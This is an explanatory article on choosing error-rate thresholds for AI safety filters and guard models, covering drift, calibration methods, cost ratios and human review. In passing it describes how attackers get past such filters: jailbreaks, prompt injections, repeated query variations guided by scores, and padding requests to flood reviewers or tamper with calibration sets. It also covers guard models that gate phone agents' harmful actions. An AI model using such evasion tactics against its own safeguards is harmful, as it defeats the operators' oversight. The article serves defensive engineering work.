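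Even if a filter isn't updated, its operating point can change from month to month because the messages change. Suppose 2% of the tutor's harmless messages are about war, and the filter wrongly blocks 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is 0.9%. When the history classes reach the Second World War, messages about war rise to 10% of harmless messages, and the false positive rate rises to about 2.5%.

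The miss rate can rise in the same way. Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful messages. If a fifth of all harmful messages then start to use new slang, which the filter misses 70% of the time, its overall miss rate rises to 30%. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its content safety service warns of delays in detecting new language.

Microsoft advises operators to measure both error rates before launch, keep monitoring, and adjust the severity level as needed. It suggests starting with perhaps 50 items per category. That is enough to find gross failures, but it would be unlikely to reveal that a 1% false positive rate had doubled, because at 1%, 50 harmless items would produce an average of only 0.5 wrong blocks.

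To tell an unannounced update from drift in the traffic, an operator needs to test the filter on both a fixed set of saved messages and fresh samples of traffic. If the results change on the saved messages, the filter has changed, but if they change only on the fresh samples, the difference comes from the messages people are sending.

### Perspective's shutdown

Shutting down a filter is the most extreme update, because it makes every threshold set for that filter useless. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as Perspective's last day of service and says the company won't offer direct migration support. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, so the shutdown will affect many thresholds.

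Operators can't simply copy a threshold tuned to Perspective to another filter. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and its threshold guidance had been validated only for particular collections of text and tasks. An item that scores 0.8 on another filter may rank much higher or lower among all items than one that scores 0.8 on Perspective.

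The forum software Discourse has a Perspective plugin. Discourse calls the plugin's default thresholds "reasonably high", which is true only on Perspective's scale. Discourse staff now recommend a plugin that uses general-purpose language models, so forums that switch will have to decide again how much to flag.

While Perspective is still running, an operator can score a sample of its own messages with both Perspective and the replacement filter. If Perspective flags 4% of them at the operator's current threshold, the operator can find the threshold at which the replacement also flags 4%. This keeps the moderators' workload the same, but not necessarily the error rates. From January, operators without saved scores will have to rely on other people's. *Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An operator could score the same texts with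 the replacement, but they may not resemble the operator's own traffic.

### Is it safer to pin a version?

Pinning keeps an operator's test results valid for longer and prevents an unexpected change in the middle of a school term, but it also leaves the operator without later fixes. For example, a product pinned to v3 of Google's Model Armor doesn't get the November 2026 improvements that made v4 better at catching jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Meanwhile, attackers can keep trying variations on the same filter until one works.

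Delaying an update is therefore more dangerous for filters that face deliberate attacks than for one that grades violence in fiction. An operator might want the newest jailbreak filter and last year's violence filter, but Model Armor doesn't allow different versions for different filters in the same configuration.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* accepts that new slurs and coded language made retraining necessary, but criticizes Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a changelog. A sensible compromise is to pin a version long enough to test its replacement, then switch. Google's 90 days are probably enough for most ordinary products if the operator starts early. Model Armor includes the version in its responses but gives only 30 days' notice before retirement.

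### Running the old and new filters side by side

During a changeover, the operator sends each message to both filters but lets only the old one block anything. An operator using Model Armor could do this with two configurations pinned to different versions. Amazon's option to report without blocking would allow the same with Classic and Standard. Google Cloud recommends trying the Latest version on real traffic patterns before using it in production.

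The operator then sorts the messages by which filter would block them. In the invented example, with the threshold left at 0.70, the result might be:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both block | 1,750 | 3,450 |
| Only the old filter blocks | 8,200 | 550 |
| Only the new filter blocks | 240 | 200 |
| Neither blocks | 984,810 | 800 |

At first the operator knows only the row totals, because nobody has labeled the messages. To compare the filters, it needs labels only for the two middle rows, where the filters disagree. Those rows contain 9,190 messages out of a million, and reviewers can label a random sample from each. The new filter wrongly blocks 240 messages that the old one allowed but allows 8,200 that the old one wrongly blocked, so it wrongly blocks 7,960 fewer overall. It catches 200 harmful messages that the old one missed but misses 550 that the old one caught, so it misses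 350 more overall.

The 800 harmful messages that both filters miss affect the miss rates but not the comparison. To estimate the miss rates, reviewers also have to look for harmful messages among those that neither filter blocked.

The old and new filters are harder to compare on replies than on prompts. When the old filter blocks a child's question, the model never writes a reply, so the new filter has nothing to check. The operator can have the model answer the blocked questions in a test environment, where no child will see the replies, and run the new filter on them.

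Once the operator has the labels, it decides which error rate to hold constant and refits the threshold to it. It can then switch a small share of users to the new filter and keep the old one available in case something goes wrong. It should also save the labeled messages as a fixed test set. Similarly, for public rankings of language models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control set's scores have changed.

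Providers can run the same comparison before they release an update. Runlayer, a security vendor, reported in its changelog that moving one of its classifiers to different hardware changed scores by at most 0.007 and changed no decisions on its comparison set. This was an easy case because the model stayed the same, but a count of changed decisions would be just as useful to an operator when a provider replaces the model.

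## Can an operator ask for a target error rate?

An operator could set a target error rate, such as "block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless messages", and have the provider adjust the threshold to meet it. A label such as "high" instead fixes the threshold, so error rates vary between categories, languages and versions. The provider can meet the target with fairly simple statistics if future messages resemble past ones. The same calculation works for harmful messages that the filter misses, but the guarantee is weaker because attackers can change what they send.

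### Capping one error

Because lowering one error rate raises the other, an operator can set a limit on one and ask for the lowest possible rate of the other:

minimize the miss rate, subject to: false positive rate ≤ *α*

Here *α* is the limit, such as 0.001. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which statisticians have long used to design hypothesis tests. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) adapted it to any classifier that produces a score. The solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate within the limit.

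A more common approach is to minimize the total number of errors, but then the threshold depends on how common harm is. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the scores of harmful and harmless items form overlapping bell curves. If the two kinds are equally common, the threshold with the fewest errors flags about 16% of the harmless items. If harmful items become twice as common as harmless ones, that threshold drops and flags 25.7% of the harmless items. A threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless items doesn't move, but it misses about 36% of the harmful ones.

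### Why a tuned threshold can miss its target

An operator can try to meet a 5% limit by taking a sample of harmless messages, called a validation set, and choosing the lowest threshold that blocks no more than 5% of them. When Tong and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, with about 500 harmless items in each sample, only about half of the thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the results over several parts of the sample, did no better.

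By chance, some samples contain a smaller share of high-scoring harmless messages than the traffic as a whole, and a threshold based on one of them will be too low. Because the operator sets the threshold exactly at the limit, it ends up too low about as often as too high.

Tong and colleagues add a margin. The operator chooses a second number, *δ*, which is the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. The provider sorts the scores of *n* harmless messages from lowest to highest and uses the *k*-th as the threshold, where *k* is the smallest number for which

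Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *α*)^*j* *α*^(*n* − *j*) ≤ *δ*

The left side is the maximum chance of exceeding the limit. With 500 harmless messages, a 5% limit and a *δ* of 5%, only 16 of the messages may score above the threshold, rather than 25. In the bell-curve example, this margin would raise the miss rate from about 36% to 44%.

The method also relies on correct labels. If some messages in the harmless sample are actually harmful, they tend to score high and raise the threshold. The filter then blocks fewer harmless messages than the limit allows and misses more harmful ones. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) presents a correction that lowers the threshold but still keeps the true rate within the limit with high probability.

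### The conformal method, step by step

Conformal prediction is a related way to set the threshold, with simpler arithmetic. Bista and colleagues apply it to filters as follows:

1. Collect *n* harmless messages that nobody used to train the classifier, and score them. This is the calibration set.
2. Score the new message, *x*, and count how many of the *n* harmless messages score at least as high.
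3. Calculate *p*(*x*) = (1 + that count) / (*n* + 1).
4. Block the message if *p*(*x*) is at most *α*.

A small *p*(*x*) means few harmless messages look as suspicious as this one. *p*(*x*) isn't the probability that the message is harmless, which also depends on how common harmful messages are.

The method works because a harmless new message from the same source as the *n* calibration messages is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, from highest to lowest. For *p*(*x*) to be at most *α*, the message has to rank in the top *α*(*n* + 1), and the chance of that is at most *α*. With 999 calibration messages and a limit of 1%, for example, the filter blocks a message only if it ranks in the top 10 of 1,000, and a harmless message has a 1% chance of doing so. Ties count against blocking, so they can only reduce that chance.

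The argument requires exchangeability, the assumption that the new harmless message comes from the same source as the calibration messages. It doesn't require a good classifier or calibrated scores. Even a filter that assigned scores at random would block no more than 1% of harmless messages, but it would catch only about 1% of harmful ones.

The smallest possible value of *p*(*x*) is 1/(*n* + 1), which occurs when no calibration message scores as high as the new one. To block anything at a limit of 0.001, the filter needs 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.001, so *n* must be at least 999. With fewer examples, it meets the limit by blocking nothing. With 999, it blocks only messages that score higher than every calibration message, so a single harmless calibration message with a score of 0.99 would make it almost useless. With 9,999, the cut-off is the tenth-highest score, so one unusual message has much less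 effect.

### On average, or with high probability?

The conformal limit holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator could draw, but the operator has only one. Suppose many operators each collect 999 harmless messages and set a limit of 0.1%. If scores are never tied, about 37% of the operators will have a true rate above 0.1%, 14% above 0.2%, and 5% above 0.3%. On the product with 995,000 harmless messages, a rate of 0.3% means about 3,000 wrong blocks when the operator expected at most 1,000.

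In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), Bates, Candès and colleagues warn that the ordinary method can fail systematically for people with "unlucky" calibration sets. They adjust the *p*-values so that the limit holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. This stronger guarantee sometimes makes the detector catch fewer outliers.

Tong and colleagues' method also gives a high-probability guarantee, and it needs at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) harmless examples. For 95% confidence, that is 59 examples for a 5% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit, about three times the conformal minimum of 999 for the 0.1% limit. Some other formulas need far more examples for an equally tight limit. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) shows only that the true rate is at most 4.3 percentage points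 above the target.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of guarantee on a monitor that raises an alarm while a chatbot is still writing. False alarms stayed within the limit on both collections of harmful conversations they used. The monitor caught nearly all the unsafe cases in one collection, where it used a classifier trained for that task, but fewer than 80% in the other, where it used scores from Llama Guard. An operator who knows that false alarms are within the limit therefore still knows little about how many unsafe cases the monitor misses.

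### A 1% target for three email classifiers

Bista and colleagues tested the conformal method on 39,935 emails from public collections. They used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 7,991 emails, about half of them phishing or spam, for the final test. One classifier was BERT, a small language model that they trained on the task. The others were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they simply asked for the probability that an email was phishing. For comparison, they also tuned an ordinary threshold for each classifier on a validation set. The target was a false positive rate of at most 1%:

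| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positive rate, tuned | Share caught, tuned | False positive rate, conformal | Share caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three classifiers, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this job.

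The tuned threshold may look worse than it should. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold that blocked at most 1% of those would be very unlikely to block 4% of similar emails in the test. The tuning procedure probably found the score that marked the top 1% and then blocked every email with that score, which many emails shared. If so, raising the threshold to the next score would have given Claude the same 0.8% without any conformal calculation. For BERT, whose scores have few ties, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

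### Why ten or eleven scores are too few

Claude never gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7, or between 0.95 and 1. All emails with the same score pass or fail together, so 11 distinct scores leave only a few places to put a threshold. For GPT-4o, one threshold produced a false positive rate of 0.1% and the next lower one produced 1.5%. The 1% target was between them, so the conformal method had to use the stricter threshold, and the share of malicious emails caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

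As a result, changing the target often has no effect. These are the shares of malicious emails caught at five limits on the false positive rate:

| Classifier | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 88.7% | 95.3% |

An operator using Claude would gain nothing by raising the error-rate limit from 1% to 5%. At a limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), Claude would catch only 4% of malicious emails, while BERT would still catch 96.8%. So a limit that low is realistic only with a classifier that produces fine-grained scores.

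Averaging several scores for each email gives an operator more distinct scores to choose a threshold from. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary randomly and averaged three scores per email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105. GPT-4o then caught 73.2% of malicious emails at a false positive rate of 0.5%, though each email needed three calls to the model. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because emails with tied scores stay tied.

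Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's share to 80.0%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, so a user might get a blocked message through by sending it again. Attackers could easily exploit this, and it would be hard to explain to users.

### When the source of email changed

The legitimate emails came from employees of Enron, the former energy company, and from a public collection by SpamAssassin, a spam filter project. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on Enron emails and tested it on SpamAssassin emails, its false positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the 1% target. When they calibrated it on SpamAssassin emails instead, the rate was 1.1%. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin emails and tested on Enron emails. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

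If such a change affects a share *ε* of the harmless traffic, the false positive rate is at most *α* + *ε*. In the earlier homework tutor example, messages about war rose from 2% to 10% of harmless traffic, so *ε* was 8%. A 1% limit would then guarantee only that the rate is no higher than 9%. The actual rate was 2.5%, but an operator couldn't tell that from the guarantee.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, for tasks such as answering questions and picking out names. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases, because the models' ordinary error rates were already above the target. Adjusting the threshold continuously in response to errors didn't bring the error rates down to the target in these cases, although it helped when the data changed gradually.

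The guarantee also ends when the provider updates the filter, so Bista and colleagues advise operators to score a fresh set of harmless messages after every change to the model or its instructions.

### Capping missed attacks when there is no score

To limit misses, a provider can calibrate on harmful messages instead of harmless ones. But if 0.5% of traffic is harmful, the provider would have to label about 200,000 randomly sampled messages to find 999 harmful ones.

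Some filters also give no score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies general-purpose language models that read a message and answer only "block" or "allow". The operator can still change such a filter's written instructions, so the researchers look for the instructions that let through the most harmless messages while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit.

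The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 versions of the instructions from one set of examples and tests them on a separate set. It calculates an upper confidence bound on each version's miss rate and discards any version whose bound is above the limit. It then chooses the remaining version that allows the most harmless messages. With 20 candidates, a bad version is more likely to pass by luck, so each one has to meet a stricter standard. This gives a high-probability guarantee, with at most a 10% chance of choosing instructions whose miss rate exceeds the limit.

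If none of the 20 versions passes, CPS returns nothing, which happened in 4 of 12 settings. The second method, CRISP, keeps rewriting the instructions in response to their errors. It gets only restricted information about the test examples, so that repeated testing doesn't invalidate the guarantee. CRISP found acceptable instructions in all 12 settings. These are its results with the model gpt-5.4-mini on two public collections of prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model), BIPIA and Deepset:

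| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless allowed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |

The limits held on new examples, and the operator could trade one error for the other by changing the limit. But even a 10% limit on misses meant blocking 22% of the harmless BIPIA items. At the same rate, a product with 995,000 harmless messages would wrongly block about 219,000 of them.

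Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA test with a different model and 50 random splits of the data. With a 20% limit on missed attacks, CRISP found acceptable instructions for 49 of the splits, and all 49 stayed within the limit. With these instructions, the filter missed 9% of attacks on average, less than half the limit, so it probably blocked more harmless messages than necessary.

Small samples explain part of this caution. Deepset had only 149 attacks for testing the instructions, so a version could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still pass CPS with a 10% limit.

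### A harm budget for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets a user set a budget for harmful actions by an AI agent that operates a phone. Before each tap, swipe or typed entry, a model called the Guardian scores how risky the action is. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends that the agent stop, reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

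CORA sets the threshold with a set of *n* labeled actions. It uses the highest threshold at which

(harmful actions that would go ahead + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

This guarantee holds on average, not with high probability. It also doesn't limit the miss rate, because the error rate is measured over every action the agent proposes, and most of those are usually harmless. If only 3% of proposed actions were harmful, an agent with no safeguard would meet a 5% budget even if it carried out every harmful action.

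With a 5% budget and 1,075 actions, CORA let 90% of actions go ahead, and 2.42% of all proposed actions were both harmful and executed. In another test with the same threshold, the figure was 5.67%, which is over the budget. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the Diagnostician released some actions the Guardian had stopped. Compared with the first test, the share of actions that went ahead was 3.4 percentage points higher, and the share that were harmful and executed was 3.3 points higher. The guarantee covers only the threshold, so it fails if a later step can release harmful actions.

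The 5% budget was also easy to meet without CORA on the researchers' own benchmark of 150 harmful tasks. An agent called AutoGLM carried out harmful actions in 3.58% of steps, compared with 4.37% for CORA's agent. But CORA's agent was more useful, since it executed about 80% of steps and AutoGLM only 44%.

### Averages that hide subgroups

A filter can meet a limit on false positives overall while far exceeding it for one kind of message. If that kind makes up a share *q* of the harmless messages, an overall limit of *α* allows a false positive rate of up to *α*/*q* for that kind. For example, if 2% of the tutor's harmless messages are about war, a 1% limit would allow the filter to block half of those messages.

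In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one public test and 26.05% of those in a harder one. An average over both would depend mostly on how many questions came from each test. A school and a university chemistry department could use the same filter, with the same advertised false positive rate, and see very different shares of their questions wrongly flagged.

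The problem can be worse for misses. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studies agents that fill in fields such as the recipient and text of an email. Text from a web page may reasonably influence what the email says, but it should never determine who receives it. One test set a 10% limit on harmful changes, averaged over all fields. Only 2.9% of fields were harmfully changed, but they included every attacked field that determined where an action would go.

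Rahman and colleagues propose a separate limit and threshold for each type of field. An operator could do the same for categories of harm or languages, but each group would need enough calibration examples, since the lowest limit the method can guarantee for a group with *n* examples is 1/(*n* + 1). Fields containing credentials, such as passwords, were so rare that each test had at most 22 examples of them. The lowest limit averaged 6.7% for the model with the most examples and 63.6% for the one with the fewest. The researchers deal with this by pooling rare, high-risk fields, so the limit for those fields again applies to an average across types.

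### Targets that no threshold can meet

A filter can always meet a limit on either its false positive rate or its miss rate, but it may not be able to meet limits on both. In the earlier example of a million messages, the lenient setting had a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 30%. An operator who wanted to keep that false positive rate but lower the miss rate to 10% would need a better classifier.

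Kotte works out a similar constraint for operators who want to limit the share of errors among the answers a system releases. If a share *μ* of all answers is wrong and the limit is *α*, the system has to withhold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of them. If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the limit is 10%, the system has to withhold at least 15.6% of all answers, even if it can identify the wrong ones perfectly. An operator can do this calculation before choosing a method, and may decide that the target would require withholding too many answers.

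### Why promises about misses are weaker

Limits on false positives and misses both depend on messages staying roughly the same. Harmless messages, which determine the false positives, change mainly for ordinary reasons, such as a new topic at school, because most people who send them aren't trying to get blocked. But attackers have a reason to change the harmful messages, which determine the misses.

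Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured how much this matters for filters that screen requests to websites. They set each filter's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, then tested the filter on a type of attack they had left out of both the training data and the threshold calculation. One such type was path traversal, which tries to reach files outside the folders a website makes public. A filter based on the small language model ModernBERT caught nearly all path traversal attacks when it had trained on others of that type. When it hadn't, it caught between 50% and 81%, depending on the training run.

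An operator could therefore keep the same limit on false positives and still see the miss rate rise from nearly zero to as much as 50% because of one new type of attack. By contrast, two commercial models, Jev and Clef, caught at least 97.6% of the attacks of each type. Both are general models that were not trained on the researchers' data, but their developers may have trained them on these public attacks.

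Attackers can also search for messages that a particular filter misses. Kisielewicz and colleagues got 43% of attacks past Jev within 300 attempts each by using its scores as a guide. Jev's answers to the same message vary, and when the researchers sent the successful attacks again, Jev flagged them 60% of the time. Clef gives the same answer every time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it within 150 attempts would keep working.

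The certified instructions have the same weakness. Jawad and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover attackers who keep trying. In a separate test, they allowed up to 100 variations of each attack and counted the attack as missed if any variation got through. With instructions from one ordinary optimization method, the filter missed 80% of attacks after 40 variations. With CRISP's strictest instructions, it missed no more than 7% after 100. This is encouraging, but the test used only 30 attacks, so 7% is two attacks.

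Attackers can also undermine limits on false positives. When Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless requests with meaningless extra parameters, Clef flagged 97% of them. An attacker could use this to overwhelm the people who review flagged requests, or could slip unusual messages into the calibration set. But neither trick directly gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot, so attackers have less reason to try them.

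A provider can therefore promise "at most 1 in 1,000 harmless messages blocked" and check the promise against ordinary traffic. A provider that promises to miss at most 10% of attacks should name the attacks covered, because the promise doesn't apply to new ones.

### Who already sets thresholds this way?

Face and fingerprint recognition systems are the most familiar precedent for setting a target error rate. The system scores how similar two images are, and its owner chooses a score threshold based on the false match rate, which is how often the system mistakes one person for another. Lowering that rate makes the system reject more genuine users. The false match rate usually describes people who aren't trying to impersonate anyone, so testers check separately whether a photograph or mask can fool the system. Safety filters also need separate measurements of ordinary error rates and resistance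 to attack.

The 5% target for each language pair in *Omnilingual MT* is another precedent. In computer security, the limit often comes from the number of false alarms that analysts have time to check. Kisielewicz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their thresholds, but a tighter limit lets more attacks through. When they lowered the share of harmless requests that the filter could flag from 5% to 0.1%, Jev caught 82% to 97% of each type of attack, and Clef caught 68% to 91%.

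Tong and colleagues apply the method to forecasts of mass killings by governments, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Their data had only 60 such cases among 6,365 records, so a model that minimized total errors could do well by almost never predicting one. They suggest that forecasters who can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases could reasonably set a 20% limit on missed killings, with 90% confidence.

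Anthropic's researchers used a similar comparison to decide whether bigger filters were better. They held resistance to attacks constant and measured how many harmless chemistry questions each filter blocked. Larger filters generally blocked fewer, so an operator with a fixed limit on misses could reduce wrong blocks by using a larger one.

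## Can an operator state what each kind of error costs?

Some operators may find it easier to compare the two kinds of error than to set a target rate for one of them. For example, an operator might say that one missed threat is as bad as 20 wrongly blocked messages. If the filter can estimate the probability that a message is harmful, that ratio is enough to set the threshold.

### From two costs to a threshold

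Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, where *C*_FP is the cost of a wrongful block. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is *p* × *C*_FN, where *C*_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

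If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The filter will then block many messages that are probably harmless. Of 21 messages right at the threshold, 20 are harmless on average, and missing the one harmful message is as bad as wrongly blocking the other 20.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. The costs don't have to be in money, and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which decision is best, so an operator only has to supply a ratio.

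In one of Elkan's examples, a bank must decide whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $2,000 payment if it is above about 3%.

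### When scores are not probabilities

A calibrated probability already takes the base rate into account. Many filters produce scores that rank messages well but aren't probabilities for the operator's own traffic, so the operator has to include the base rate separately. If *π* is the share of messages that are harmful, the average cost per message is

(1 − *π*) × false positive rate × *C*_FP + *π* × miss rate × *C*_FN

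Lowering the threshold, which moves the filter up its ROC curve, is worth doing until the slope of the curve falls to

((1 − *π*) / *π*) × (*C*_FP / *C*_FN)

If 0.5% of messages are harmful and missing one is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless message, the slope is 199/20, or about 10. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the share of harmful messages caught rises at least ten times as fast as the share of harmless messages blocked. If 5% of messages are harmful, the slope is about 1, and the best threshold is much lower.

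An operator can use the same calculation to choose between the strict and lenient settings in the earlier example of a million messages. With the ratio at 20, the strict setting's errors are equivalent to 9,950 + 500 × 20 = 19,950 wrongful blocks, and the lenient setting's to 995 + 1,500 × 20 = 30,995. The two settings are equally bad at a ratio of about 9. The operator of the children's tutor would presumably set the ratio above that, and the operator of the crime-fiction tool might set it below.

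Some filters assume a base rate that is far from the operator's. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe. It turns the ratio into a probability by assuming that half of all messages are unsafe. If the true base rate is 0.5%, a message that the filter scores at 90% has only a 4.3% probability of being harmful. An operator who considers missing a harmful message 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should therefore allow it. Elkan gives a formula for the same correction, which works if the proportion of harmful messages has changed but harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before.

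*Safety-Flag* uses the cost formula to choose between models. Half of its test items were harmful. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 18.6% of the harmless items and missed 8.7% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. If 5% of traffic is harmful and the two errors are equally bad, OLMo has the lower expected cost, at 0.12 per message compared with 0.18 for Qwen. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, Qwen has the lower expected cost, at 0.22 compared with 0.36.

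The comparison leaves out the option of having no filter. With 5% harmful traffic and equal costs, having no filter would cost 0.05 per message, less than either model. With 0.5% harmful traffic and a cost ratio of 20, it would cost 0.10, compared with 0.15 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen. Both models would probably produce fewer false positives on ordinary traffic than on these test items, but an operator should still check that its filter costs less than having none.

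### Human review and more serious harms

An operator with human moderators can take a third action, which is to hold a message until a moderator checks it. Suppose a review costs *C*_R and reviewers miss a share *m* of the harmful messages they see but never block a harmless one. The expected cost of a review is then *C*_R + *m* × *p* × *C*_FN, and the operator picks whichever of the three actions has the lowest expected cost.

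The table shows the result if a wrongful block costs 1, a review costs 0.5 and reviewers miss 5% of harmful messages. The costs of a miss are invented:

| Possible harm | Cost of a miss | Threshold without review | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2 | 33% | below 26% | 26–45% | above 45% |
| Threat | 20 | 4.8% | below 2.6% | 2.6–25% | above 25% |
| Suicide instructions | 200 | 0.5% | below 0.26% | 0.26–4.5% | above 4.5% |

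The filter would allow a message with a 10% chance of being harmful if the possible harm is an insult, send it to a reviewer if the harm is a threat, and block it if the harm is suicide instructions. A filter that gives separate probabilities for different harms can add up the expected costs. For example, letting through a message with a 3% chance of being a threat and a 1% chance of being suicide instructions has an expected cost of 0.03 × 20 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.6. Blocking it has an expected cost of 0.96, so without reviewers the filter should block it even though it is 96% likely to be harmless.

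Even with perfect reviewers, review is worthwhile only if it costs less than *C*_FP × *C*_FN / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN). When the two errors are equally bad, this limit is half the cost of an error, because an operator who goes with the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, use the costs of errors and reviews to decide which of a language model's labels a person should check. A second model estimates the chance that each label is right, and doubtful items go to a reviewer. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. On one test set with 150 errors, they report that trusting every GPT-4o-mini label cost $127, while their method cost $38 and sent 148 items to reviewers.

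Most of that saving seems to come from counting the same benefit twice. Their formula adds a cost for each error that gets through and subtracts the same amount for each error a reviewer catches. Reviewers caught about 100 of the 150 errors, judging from the published figures. If each cost is counted once, the remaining errors and the 148 reviews cost about $120, only slightly less than trusting every label. Elkan warned about this kind of mistake in 2001, after finding costs measured from inconsistent starting points in a public dataset on bank loans.

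Human review also depends on the filter being less confident when it is wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, sending the least confident half of the items to a person cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%.

### What overconfidence does to the ratio

The cost rule compares a filter's score with a probability, so it goes wrong if the score isn't an accurate probability. An overconfident filter gives scores too close to 0% or 100%. For example, it might give a score of 1% to a group of messages when 10% of them are harmful, and a threshold of 4.8% would let them all through.

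Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibrated scores, divides the log-odds of each score by a constant *T*, which is above 1 for an overconfident filter. If an operator applies a cost ratio of *r* to the uncorrected scores, the filter behaves as if the ratio were *r* to the power 1/*T*. For the general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so an operator who asked for a ratio of 20 would get about 3 at the lowest *T* and 1.4 at the highest.

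Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open filters on twelve public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. For prompts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several filters made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

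Jailbreaks made calibration worse. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on jailbreak prompts but a calibration gap of 34.9%. The gap also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. For Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. If an operator switched chatbots, its filter's scores could therefore mean something different.

Liu and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require retraining. The first was temperature scaling. The second, contextual calibration, measures the filter's bias on a blank message and corrects for it. The third estimates the bias from a batch of unlabeled messages. The gains were small. Temperature scaling reduced Llama Guard 3's gap on responses from 24.0% to 22.0%, while contextual calibration increased it to 30.6%.

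Some of these figures partly reflect the mix of items in the benchmarks. Two of the prompt collections contain only harmful requests, so even a filter calibrated for mixed traffic would look badly calibrated on them. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's gap to 0.2% or less on both collections, probably by making the filter label almost everything unsafe. But it raised the gap from 33.8% to 58.7% on a collection of ordinary moderation examples.

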